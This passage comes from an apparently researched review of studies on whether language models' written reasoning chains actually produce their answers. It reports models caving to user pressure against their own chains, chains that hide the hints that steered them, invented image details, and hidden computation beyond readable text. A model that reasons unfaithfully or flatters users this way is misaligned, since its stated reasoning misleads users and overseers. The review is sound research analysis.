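Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, though the article gives no test results to support this. He added that it would be interesting to revisit the experiments.

GPT-5.2, the newest model in the puzzle studies described here, still usually failed on some steps. Pushkin and Abbé ran it at low reasoning effort and on isolated moves, so their results don't contradict Bubeck's claim about later models. A convincing retest would use the original puzzles without tools and report the success rate, the position of the first error and the length of the chains. A later first error would show better execution, and chains that kept growing with the puzzle would show that the models no longer cut their work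 short.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who attributes much of what reasoning models do to approximate retrieval, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple team had found the limit of what the models' training enabled them to follow, which he calls the "inference horizon". He accepts that newer models have pushed this limit further, but thinks they have mostly learned from more examples and better rewards, and probably haven't learned the algorithm itself. MAKER's results show that a model can apply the Hanoi rule at any point in a very long solution when the prompt states the rule. They don't show whether a model that solves the puzzle unaided has learned it.

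Tal Linzen is a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory has published results similar to Apple's. He thinks it is less important whether AI systems are said to reason than whether they apply an algorithm reliably.

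## Whether the written chain produces the answer

Most of the tests described so far judge a model by its answers and assume that its chain helped to produce them. The argument from consistency makes the same assumption in its second premise. Suppose a model writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 for the cafeteria problem. It may or may not then answer 9. If it does, the 9 may have come from that calculation or from somewhere else, such as an answer key left in the prompt. One can also change the result of the first step from 3 to 4 and see whether the model answers 10.

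These are questions about agreement, faithfulness and causal effect, and researchers test them separately.

### Right chains with wrong answers

A model's final answer differs more often from the one its chain reaches when a user keeps objecting. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times. The challenges expressed doubt, appealed to experts or suggested a wrong answer, but never gave new evidence. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, then read each chain without seeing the question or the correct answer, and reported which answer the chain reached. Because some of the chains were Qwen's own, the researchers had GPT-4o check a sample. It included 100 chains for which Qwen had reported the correct answer although the model's final answer was wrong. GPT-4o agreed with Qwen on 86 of these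 and named a different answer for one.

In one case, the correct answer to a question about tonsils was C. After the user wrote "Are you sure?", Qwen went through the options again and concluded in its chain that the answer was C, but it replied D.

On 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one 12% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 30% of the time with it off. When the answer first turned wrong, the chain was still right in 51% of cases with reasoning mode on and 13% with it off. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch between the chain and the answer.

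Multiplying these figures suggests a smaller effect. With reasoning mode on, the share of questions with a right chain and a wrong answer rose from roughly 4% to 6%, while the share with both wrong fell from about 26% to 6%. Reasoning mode mainly kept the chain right under pressure, but the answer was sometimes still wrong.

Li and colleagues also measured which letter Qwen was most likely to write immediately after its chain. When the chain was right but the final answer was wrong, the most likely letter was the correct one in 84% of cases, and the correct letter's probability averaged 0.82 across all such cases. They suggest that the user's wrong suggestion overrides the chain while the model writes its reply. Some of these wrong answers could also be due to chance, because a model that chooses words partly at random will sometimes write a less probable letter. Regenerating the answer to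 match the chain lowered accuracy by about two points, apparently because a chain written under pressure also discusses the user's wrong answer.

The gap was much smaller on GSM8K's school word problems, where the answer is the last number in the calculation. Qwen's answer turned wrong on only 4% of them, and the chain was still right in 8 of those 25 cases. Earlier examples of right chains with wrong answers include the nonsense strings that GPT-4 decoded correctly and then changed, and cases from DataAlchemy. Scoring only the answers counts all of these as reasoning failures, although the steps were sound.

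### Influences missing from the chain

An answer can also agree with a chain that leaves out the real reason for it. To test for this, researchers plant a reason and look for it in the chain. They ask a question plainly, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain should acknowledge it:

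faithfulness rate = switches in which the chain acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Researchers at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, with six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives their results as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and five of the six kinds added text to the prompt. Young judged the chains in two ways. In the first, he searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. In the second, he asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the chain depended on the hint.

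| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

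The results of the phrase search and the judge differ most on the professor hint. A chain can mention the professor and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depends on the hint may not. A faithfulness rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint.

Claude's judgements put the overall rate at 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 84.9% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints, which are easier to mention.

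These rates cover only cases where a hint changed the answer. The five text hints appeared in 29,880 prompts and changed the answer in 10,276. Claude found no acknowledgement of the hint in 3,115 of those, so an unacknowledged hint changed the answer in about 10% of the 29,880 prompts.

A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. On a question with four options, a model that drops its first answer and picks another at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions and counting only those that the model answered correctly without the wrong hint.

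A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one option, which doesn't require giving reasons. In either case, users who can't see the chain usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the method itself, arguing that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, if a hint leads a model to examine one option first and the written steps then decide the answer, the chain is incomplete but not false.

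The hint results show that when a chain does not mention an influence, this is weak evidence that the influence was absent. For the argument from consistency, the most important such influence is a memorised solution. Llama 4 Maverick worked through the peach-drink problem using a fraction that appeared only in the original version, and its chain contained a clue to the number's source that only a reader who knew the original would notice. The hint tests do not show that the written steps generally have no effect on the answer, because the tests offer models an easy shortcut that most new problems lack.

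### Opposite questions with the same answer

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful chains in prompts without hints (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They gave 15 leading models and one pretrained baseline 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times.

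One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. In a larger sample, it answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200. Each chain looks reasonable by itself, but no single rule for comparing places supports both.

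Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The question it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
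|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The researchers suggest that a model leans towards one answer because of the form of the question, then writes a chain to justify it. They acknowledge that the two wordings might instead lead the model to recall different facts and so reach different answers. In that case, the chain could be an accurate record of reasoning from unreliable memory. However, they found signs of the leaning inside the networks before the chain began, and some models kept their facts fixed for one question but altered them for the other. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs, about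 76% of those pairs still qualified, so most were not due to chance.

The reasoning models' very low rates support the second premise. But the test detects only a strong leaning towards yes or no on simple comparisons, and would miss any influence that affects both questions in a pair equally. Claude's rate of 0.04% is therefore not the share of its chains that are unfaithful.

The same researchers found that, on hard mathematics problems, models sometimes reached the correct answer through a clearly illogical step that they presented as rigorous, then classified that step as illogical in a separate prompt. This fault matters more for long proofs than the yes-or-no leaning does, because a correct answer can hide the illogical step.

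### Reasoning about images that were never there

It is usually hard to prove that a chain gives false reasons, because nobody can see the real ones. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking models about images without attaching them, so any visual details in the answers had to be invented. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models described such details, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. With the instructions that testers commonly add to such prompts, most models did so 90–100% of the time. They invented car number plates and, for medical questions, a disproportionate number of serious diseases.

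Four leading models still answered many questions correctly without the images, keeping on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy on six standard tests of image and video understanding. Guessing explains part of this. On four-option questions, a model that normally scores 80% would keep 31% of its accuracy by choosing at random. The rest must come from general knowledge, the wording of the questions or memorised test items.

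To test how much the wording of questions reveals about their answers, the researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the test, the model outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the genuine ones.

These chains cite evidence that did not exist, so they can't describe how the models reached their answers. They look the same as chains about real images, so a reader could not tell from their orderly steps or correct conclusions that the evidence was invented. The result does not show that models ignore images they do receive, since accuracy rose when the images were present. It also has little bearing on text problems, because a model given a complete word problem has no missing evidence to invent.

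The models did much worse when they were told there was no image and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models answer in a different way when they invent a description than when they openly guess. If so, even a false reasoning chain may help a model use what it learned in training, although being told to guess could also make its answers more cautious.

### Editing a chain in progress

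Researchers can test directly whether a chain affects the answer by changing the chain. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains off after each sentence and had the model answer at that point. If a ten-sentence chain gives the same answer from the second sentence onwards, the answer was probably fixed by then, which would make the other eight sentences post hoc reasoning. The paper notes that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since an explanation written after the answer is fixed may be accurate.

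*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports the distinction between a chain the model did not need and an unfaithful one. Models gave the same answer with and without a chain mostly on questions where they strongly favoured one answer from the start, but unfaithful chains were more common where that preference was weak.

Planting an error in the chain is a more demanding test than cutting it short. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems and had the models finish them. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half of the total. The planted line was 42 + 14 = 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. Given the correct line, it answered 28.

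| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a wrong sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The low scores in the last column support the second premise, because a model that turns a wrong 54 into a wrong 27 is using the number in its text. The high scores are harder to interpret, because a strong model might either ignore the given text or read it and correct the error. Gemini 3 Flash corrected the error in one published example, labelling the planted number a typo and recalculating it.

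Other edits mattered less. Changing the units partway through lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on average, although many of the questions did not specify a unit for the answer. Adding a false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered it by 2.8 points, leaving out steps by 2.2 and adding irrelevant remarks by 0.4. Each result comes from 100 problems per model, so a change of one or two points for a single model means little.

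The beginnings in that study came from the dataset, and a model may treat someone else's text differently from its own. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited chains that nine open reasoning models had written themselves. They interrupted each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

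- Two kept the content correct: a step written by another model, and a rewording of the whole chain so far.
- Two added noise: random characters, and a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the start of a chain about a different subject.

The model then continued from the edited text eight times. Von Recum and colleagues counted it as robust if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer. Most models scored close to perfect on mathematics, science and logic. Early edits did more harm than late ones. Even after five successive wrong steps, with the model's own reasoning between them, the two strongest models stayed above 99%.

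The chains often show how the models recovered. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery and the American Constitution, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number, then returned to the problem. Recovery could take a lot of text. For the smallest model, the Wikipedia passage made the rest of the chain more than seven times as long.

Rewording harmed performance most consistently, although it left the mathematics unchanged. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", normally appear in about 15% of sentences. They appeared in 7% of sentences in the reworded chains, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 8% of sentences. For several models, the rest of the chain became about 60% shorter, and accuracy fell. A check of 100 reworded chains found that they had kept their meaning, so lost content is unlikely to be the main cause.

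This shows that the text influences the answer, but partly through its style. A phrase such as "wait" contains no information about the problem but makes another check more likely. Adding "Wait" after the edit raised recovery from an unrelated chain by about 20 points when the edit came early, but raised recovery from a wrong step by only one point.

In another experiment, one model began a reasoning chain and another took over 30% of the way through. QwQ-32B, the stronger model, answered 97% of problems correctly when it continued chains from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller model answered 67% correctly when it continued QwQ-32B's chains, barely more than the 65% it achieved with its own. Accuracy therefore depended much more on the model that finished the chain than on the one that began it.

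All nine models, including the smallest, had already solved every problem in these tests. The large models may have needed little of the text they lost, so high recovery rates on these problems don't show that the chain is unnecessary on hard ones. Recovery also isn't evidence that the models lack a general procedure, since a person who understands a calculation can find and correct a wrong line, while someone following a fixed template might continue from the error.

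### Steps with little effect

The results so far concern whole chains or single planted errors. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tried to measure the effect of every step. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked the model for its final answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

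score of a step = ½ × (size of the effect with earlier steps intact + size of the effect with earlier steps changed)

Suppose a chain reaches the answer 9 and then includes a step that checks it. If the earlier steps are intact, corrupting the check lowers the probability of answering 9 from 0.97 to 0.95, an effect of 0.02. If the earlier steps are changed, the probability is 0.50 with a correct check and 0.10 with a corrupted one, an effect of 0.40. The check's score is the average of the two effects, 0.21. The second measurement is needed because a useful step can seem to have little or no effect when another step contains the same information.

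Zhao, Sun and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many of these steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks that looked like moments of insight.

The score probably understates the value of early steps. If a problem needs forty steps, a model forced to answer after the second may have almost no chance of being right, whether or not that step is correct. The second step will then score close to zero, even if the remaining 38 build on it. Later steps do tend to score higher, but this could be because of this bias or because they matter more.

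Deleting steps from the chain partly addresses this concern. Accuracy held up fairly well when the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of the steps and asked for the answer again, but fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. However, the model had already used the deleted steps to write the remaining ones, and those may contain all the results it needs to answer.

A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that some of the text is unnecessary. The researchers removed the low-scoring half of the text from each of 300 chains and fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on the rest. Its chains on new MATH problems shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. The chains were therefore one third shorter. The paper gives the cut as 66%, which is close to the share that remained. The model wrote these shorter chains from the start, so it could not draw on the omitted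 text.

This affects the argument from consistency because many of the steps that make chains look alike may contribute little to the answer. Restating the question and checking a finished result are prominent in the shared pattern that Marjanović and colleagues described. Two chains could match closely in such steps but differ in the few that decide the answer.

### Training on wrong or scrambled chains

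If the meaning of the steps produces the answer, training a model on meaningless steps should ruin its answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, who suspects that reasoning models rely on approximate retrieval, has tested this prediction several times with his group.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained networks with half a billion parameters to find paths through mazes. The training chains recorded each step of a standard search algorithm, so a program could check them. Some networks were trained on chains from other mazes. They solved about as many mazes as networks trained on correct chains, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy without making the chains more valid.

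*Position* (2025), a position paper from the same group, reports a similar result for question answering. Models fine-tuned on incorrect chains with correct final answers outperformed those fine-tuned on correct chains.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same researchers, shows that this does not hold for every task. The study used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. A typical problem lists how many animals live in each habitat and how many organs each animal has, in random order and with irrelevant facts mixed in. Because a program generates each problem, the quantities that every step should use are known. The researchers trained networks of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, changing only the chains.

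| Chains in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Chains from other problems were worse than no chains. The 82% comes mostly from short problems. On long problems, these networks did little better than the roughly 15% that a network would get by always answering zero, a common answer in this dataset. Correct chains made a large difference on long problems, so their content clearly helped.

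Light scrambling did no harm, even though the scrambled chains never passed the checker. The scrambled block still contained the right names and numbers, and the sentences after it were intact, so most of the useful content survived. A chain can therefore work without being readable as a derivation, but its content may still matter.

The two studies' results may differ because their tasks require different things from the chain, though neither paper establishes this. A chain for a word problem has to store numbers that later steps need, so numbers from another problem are useless. In the mazes, a wrong chain may still have given the network extra tokens over which to compute, or made the training task easier in some other way.

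Even the networks trained only on correct chains wrote invalid ones more often as the problems grew longer. The share of their correct answers that came with an invalid chain rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23 operations, which was longer than any problem in training. About half of these invalid chains had no visible mistake in form or arithmetic, but used the wrong quantities from the problem.

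Luck could explain many of the correct answers that came with invalid chains. At 23 operations, 2,470 of the 4,096 problems had a wrong answer, an invalid chain, or both. If the network got 15% of those right by chance, it would produce about 370 correct answers with invalid chains, half the observed number. But the trend still matters for the argument from consistency, because a right answer became weaker evidence of sound steps as the problems moved away from the training data.

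All these networks are small and narrowly trained, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to leading models. They also point out that a network may have done useful reasoning internally even if its written chain is invalid.

### What models can do without a chain

The chain matters most when a problem needs more consecutive steps than a network can perform internally. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. To perform more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Ran-Milo and colleagues' railway task is one such problem.

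*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a way to estimate this limit. Opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of computations a model can perform without passing through readable text such as its chain. Redwood treats it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model could do unseen. It sets a bound on what is possible but does not show what a particular model has learned to do.

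Experiments give a rougher but more practical limit. The iGSM networks trained on chains from other problems had to find their answers without useful text. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, 82–96% of those with five to seven, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, the limit for DeepSeek-V3 was six steps.

The limit is higher in newer models, and meaningless text can raise it further. The rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tested did not help the models of 2022, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has since found that models can solve longer mathematics problems without a chain if the prompt includes filler tokens or repeats the question. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it does not let the model write down a result and build on it. It should therefore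 help less with long calculations where each step depends on the last.

A tester can check whether a model needs a written chain to solve a problem by also asking for the answer alone. In Liang and colleagues' Atom-Task, models solved most of the longest tasks with a chain and very few without one. The second premise, that the written chain produces the answer, is well supported there, so consistent chains are evidence of how the model works. If a model solves a problem just as often without a chain, a consistent chain is much weaker evidence.

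## Whether one general method lies behind the chains

Even when a model needs its chain to reach an answer, the steps could come from several sources. The third premise of the argument from consistency is that a general procedure explains consistent chains better than alternatives such as a template. A model using a general procedure works out the steps from the structure of the problem, whereas a model using a template only fills in the slots.

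Subbarao Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is a third explanation. Kambhampati argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that a language model reconstructs a likely continuation of the prompt word by word, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the chain works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Related words may help by making a suitable continuation more likely, even if they don't form a valid argument. Valmeekam and colleagues, from the same group, suggest studying chains as additions to the prompt, though they call this idea speculative.

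| Explanation | Where the model should succeed | Typical error | Effect of a related but invalid chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General procedure | On any problem whose steps it can carry out, however unusual the wording | Slips, which add up as the problem gets longer | Harmful, unless the model notices the fault |
| Templates | On familiar kinds of problem with new details | A complete familiar solution to a problem that needs a different one | Harmful, because later steps use the wrong results |
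| Approximate retrieval | On problems that resemble the training text, more so the closer the resemblance | A likely answer to a similar problem | Possibly helpful |

The earlier experiments with corrupted chains give mixed evidence, since wrong chains worked about as well as correct ones for mazes but worsened performance on word problems. Neither result is a fair test of Kambhampati's idea, because these small networks had not memorised a large body of text that a chain could help them recall.

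Kambhampati proposes making retrieval harder without changing the problem, for example by replacing the familiar words in a planning puzzle with invented ones. A large drop in accuracy would be evidence of retrieval, although invented words could also confuse a solver that uses a general procedure. A model could combine retrieval with a general procedure by retrieving the description of an algorithm and then carrying it out correctly.

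### Grouping solutions by method

The most direct approach is to measure strategy consistency, the use of one method on problems that share a structure. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, did this with the school problems of GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o read a model's solutions to the 50 variants of each problem and grouped them by method:

strategy consistency = solutions in the largest group ÷ all solutions

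Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.3% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.4%, so on average about 44 of the 50 solutions used the most common method.

Both small models had received special training in two stages. In the first, they learned to imitate a larger model's descriptions of how to solve each training problem, which used variable names and no numbers. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded right answers, with a bonus for confidence in the intermediate results and a penalty for confidence when the answer was wrong. The first stage alone gave Llama a consistency score 4.5 points higher than standard training did, but made little difference to Qwen.

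The scores depend on how GPT-4o groups the solutions. In the cafeteria problem, one solution might subtract 20 before adding 6 and another might add first, and GPT-4o could count these as one method or two. A model that always used the same method would still score 88% if GPT-4o wrongly put 6 of its 50 solutions in other groups. GPT-4o could also group different methods together if it relied on wording. Wang and Zhang report no comparison with human judges. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge solutions to riddles, its judgments often differed from people's.

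A model can also use the wrong method consistently. In one problem, Marcy would get a pension of $50,000 a year after 40 years of work. After her first 20 years, she earns 5% of that pension for each further year, and she leaves after 30 years. She has therefore earned 10 × 5%, or half the pension, which is $25,000 a year. Before the special training, Llama treated this as a compound interest problem and answered $265,830. If it did the same on all 50 variants, its strategy consistency would be 100% and its accuracy would be zero.

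Even if the judge made no mistakes and the method was correct, a model could still be following a template, since templates also work well with new names and numbers. The altered riddles are a better test because they look like the originals but need a different method. Many models still used the old method on them.

The same study's accuracy results are somewhat better evidence. After training on GSM8K alone, four small models averaged 81.4% on five other sets of school problems, compared with 77.6% after standard training. Shorter solutions don't explain the gain, since Llama scored 86.0% on GSM8K itself after learning from solutions without numbers, but only 78.5% after learning from equally short solutions that kept the numbers. Separating the method from the numbers seems to help a model learn the method. But all five sets are school arithmetic, so a better stock of templates could produce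 the same gain.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model's stated rule is more informative than its answer, because the rule implies what the model would do in untested cases. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Melanie Mitchell's group (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collected such rules from three reasoning models and from people. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of digits, with one digit for each colour, and had to give the new grid and state the rule in words.

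The researchers classed each rule as intended, unintended or incorrect. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something the designers did not mean to matter. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the rarest digits, sorted them by size and took the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but it could have given a wrong one if different digits had stood for the same colours.

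| Solver | Right grids | Share of right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

O3 thus got slightly more grids right than people did, but it relied on an unintended or incorrect rule about four times as often. The size of this gap is uncertain because, for about 19% of the grids people got right, they either gave no rule or gave one that the researchers could not classify. If people had used unintended rules for all of those grids, their figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since fewer than one in ten of people's classifiable rules were unintended or incorrect. People also saw coloured images instead of digits, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with digits.

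The stated rule may not be the one the model used. The grid followed the rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, but this could also happen if a model found the grid first and then wrote a rule to fit it.

Each model tried 48 puzzles three times. The overall share of each class of rule was stable, but all three attempts at a puzzle gave the same class only 54–56% of the time. Some of this variation comes from the classification, since two annotators agreed on only about 85% of rules. But any two attempts at a puzzle gave the same class only 66–71% of the time, so the models do seem to have switched between classes.

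An unintended rule may come from a general method rather than a memorised template. A model is unlikely to have memorised a rule that picks the second smallest of the rarest digits, and a general procedure for finding patterns could well produce one from a table of digits. But the rule may fail on the next grid, so a right answer that relies on it is weaker evidence that the model will succeed on new cases.

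Accuracy can also understate what a model has worked out. When given the puzzles as images and allowed to run Python code, models often found the intended rule but could not apply it. The o3 model stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, while the figures for Gemini were 23.5% and 5.8%.

These three models date from 2025. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably newer open models apply one rule to many grids in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

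If every grid had the same 63.5% chance of success, the model would solve all ten about 1% of the time, so some puzzles must be much easier for it than others. In 70% of the puzzles it solved some grids but not all. It may have found a rule that works only for some grids, or found the right rule and sometimes misapplied it. A model that had the right rule for every puzzle but made a mistake on one grid in ten would solve only 35% of the puzzles completely. Asking for the rule as well, as Beger and colleagues did, would help to tell these causes apart.

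Three examples may also be too few to determine the rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters on the examples from these puzzles. It fully solved 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle and 58% with 24. With only three, the network may have learned partial rules that the extra examples would have ruled out, much as training on more varied tasks prevents a model from learning narrow rules such as "after ROT comes SHIFT".

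### Chains passed from one model to another

If a chain expresses a general method, other models should be able to follow it. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?* with five open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took one model's chain, used a second model to remove any statement of the final answer, and gave the result to a third model in place of its own chain. The tasks were 100 medical calculations based on patient notes and 100 puzzles that each required finding the rule behind five input-output pairs.

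On the medical calculations, pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time without a shared chain and 66% of the time with one. On the puzzles, where the score measures how similar two answers are in meaning, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

Many of the shared answers were wrong. With shared chains, the models' average accuracy on the medical calculations never exceeded 40%. Since they agreed 66% of the time, pairs of models must have given the same wrong answer at least 26% of the time. A weak model's chain could also mislead a stronger model. Gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 45% with an empty chain to 24% with a chain from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

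These results support the second premise, that the chain influences the answer, more than the third. A model with a reliable procedure of its own would have had reason to reject a faulty chain. The researchers also removed only the final answers from the chains, not the intermediate results. If a chain for the cafeteria problem stops at "3 + 6", the next model only has to add two numbers, so agreement doesn't show that it understood the method. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that models may agree because they share a bias towards a particular explanation, and at least three of the five models belong to the Qwen family or build on it.

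Reinforcement learning can increase this agreement without making the answers more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical calculations and gave its chains to the five other models. Agreement among those models rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 29%. For a second model, from Meta's Llama family, both agreement and accuracy rose.

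People also seem to prefer the chains that produce agreement. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated how clear and easy to follow four kinds of chain were. Their ratings were more closely related to agreement between models than to accuracy, although four kinds are too few to establish a general relationship. A chain can evidently be easy for both people and models to follow and still lead to a wrong answer.

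### Shared patterns inside the network

A general procedure should also leave similar traces inside the network on different tasks. Mondorf and colleagues looked for these traces in Qwen3.5-27B's internal states, the numbers it computes at each layer. They recorded the state after the model had read a puzzle's examples, and labelled each puzzle by its operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. They then measured how often a puzzle's state was closer to the state for another puzzle with the same operation than to the state for one with a different operation. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

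The score peaked at 73.4% in a middle layer. It was still 71.6% when Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles that looked alike, whereas a comparison based on visual features alone scored 60.0%. The model therefore represents something about the operation beyond the appearance of the grids. This is some evidence against templates tied to a particular layout, but not against templates organised by operation. Mondorf and colleagues also note that the result is only a correlation. To test whether the model uses these states to solve the puzzles, researchers would have to change the states and see whether its answers change.

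Another approach is to train a classifier on the internal states for one task and test it on others. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a question followed by one possible answer. For each token, they recorded how the state changed between layers:

change at a layer = state after the layer − state before it

The researchers trained a small second network to use these changes to tell right answers from wrong ones. They trained it on one set of questions at a time and tested it on eight others. They compared it with a linear probe, a simpler classifier that uses the states at a single middle layer. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight unseen sets.

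| Training questions | Classifier using changes | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science, unrelated to the grid puzzles) | 79.3% | 70.5% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 76.8% | 65.1% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 64.9% | 59.2% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 53.0% | 50.6% |

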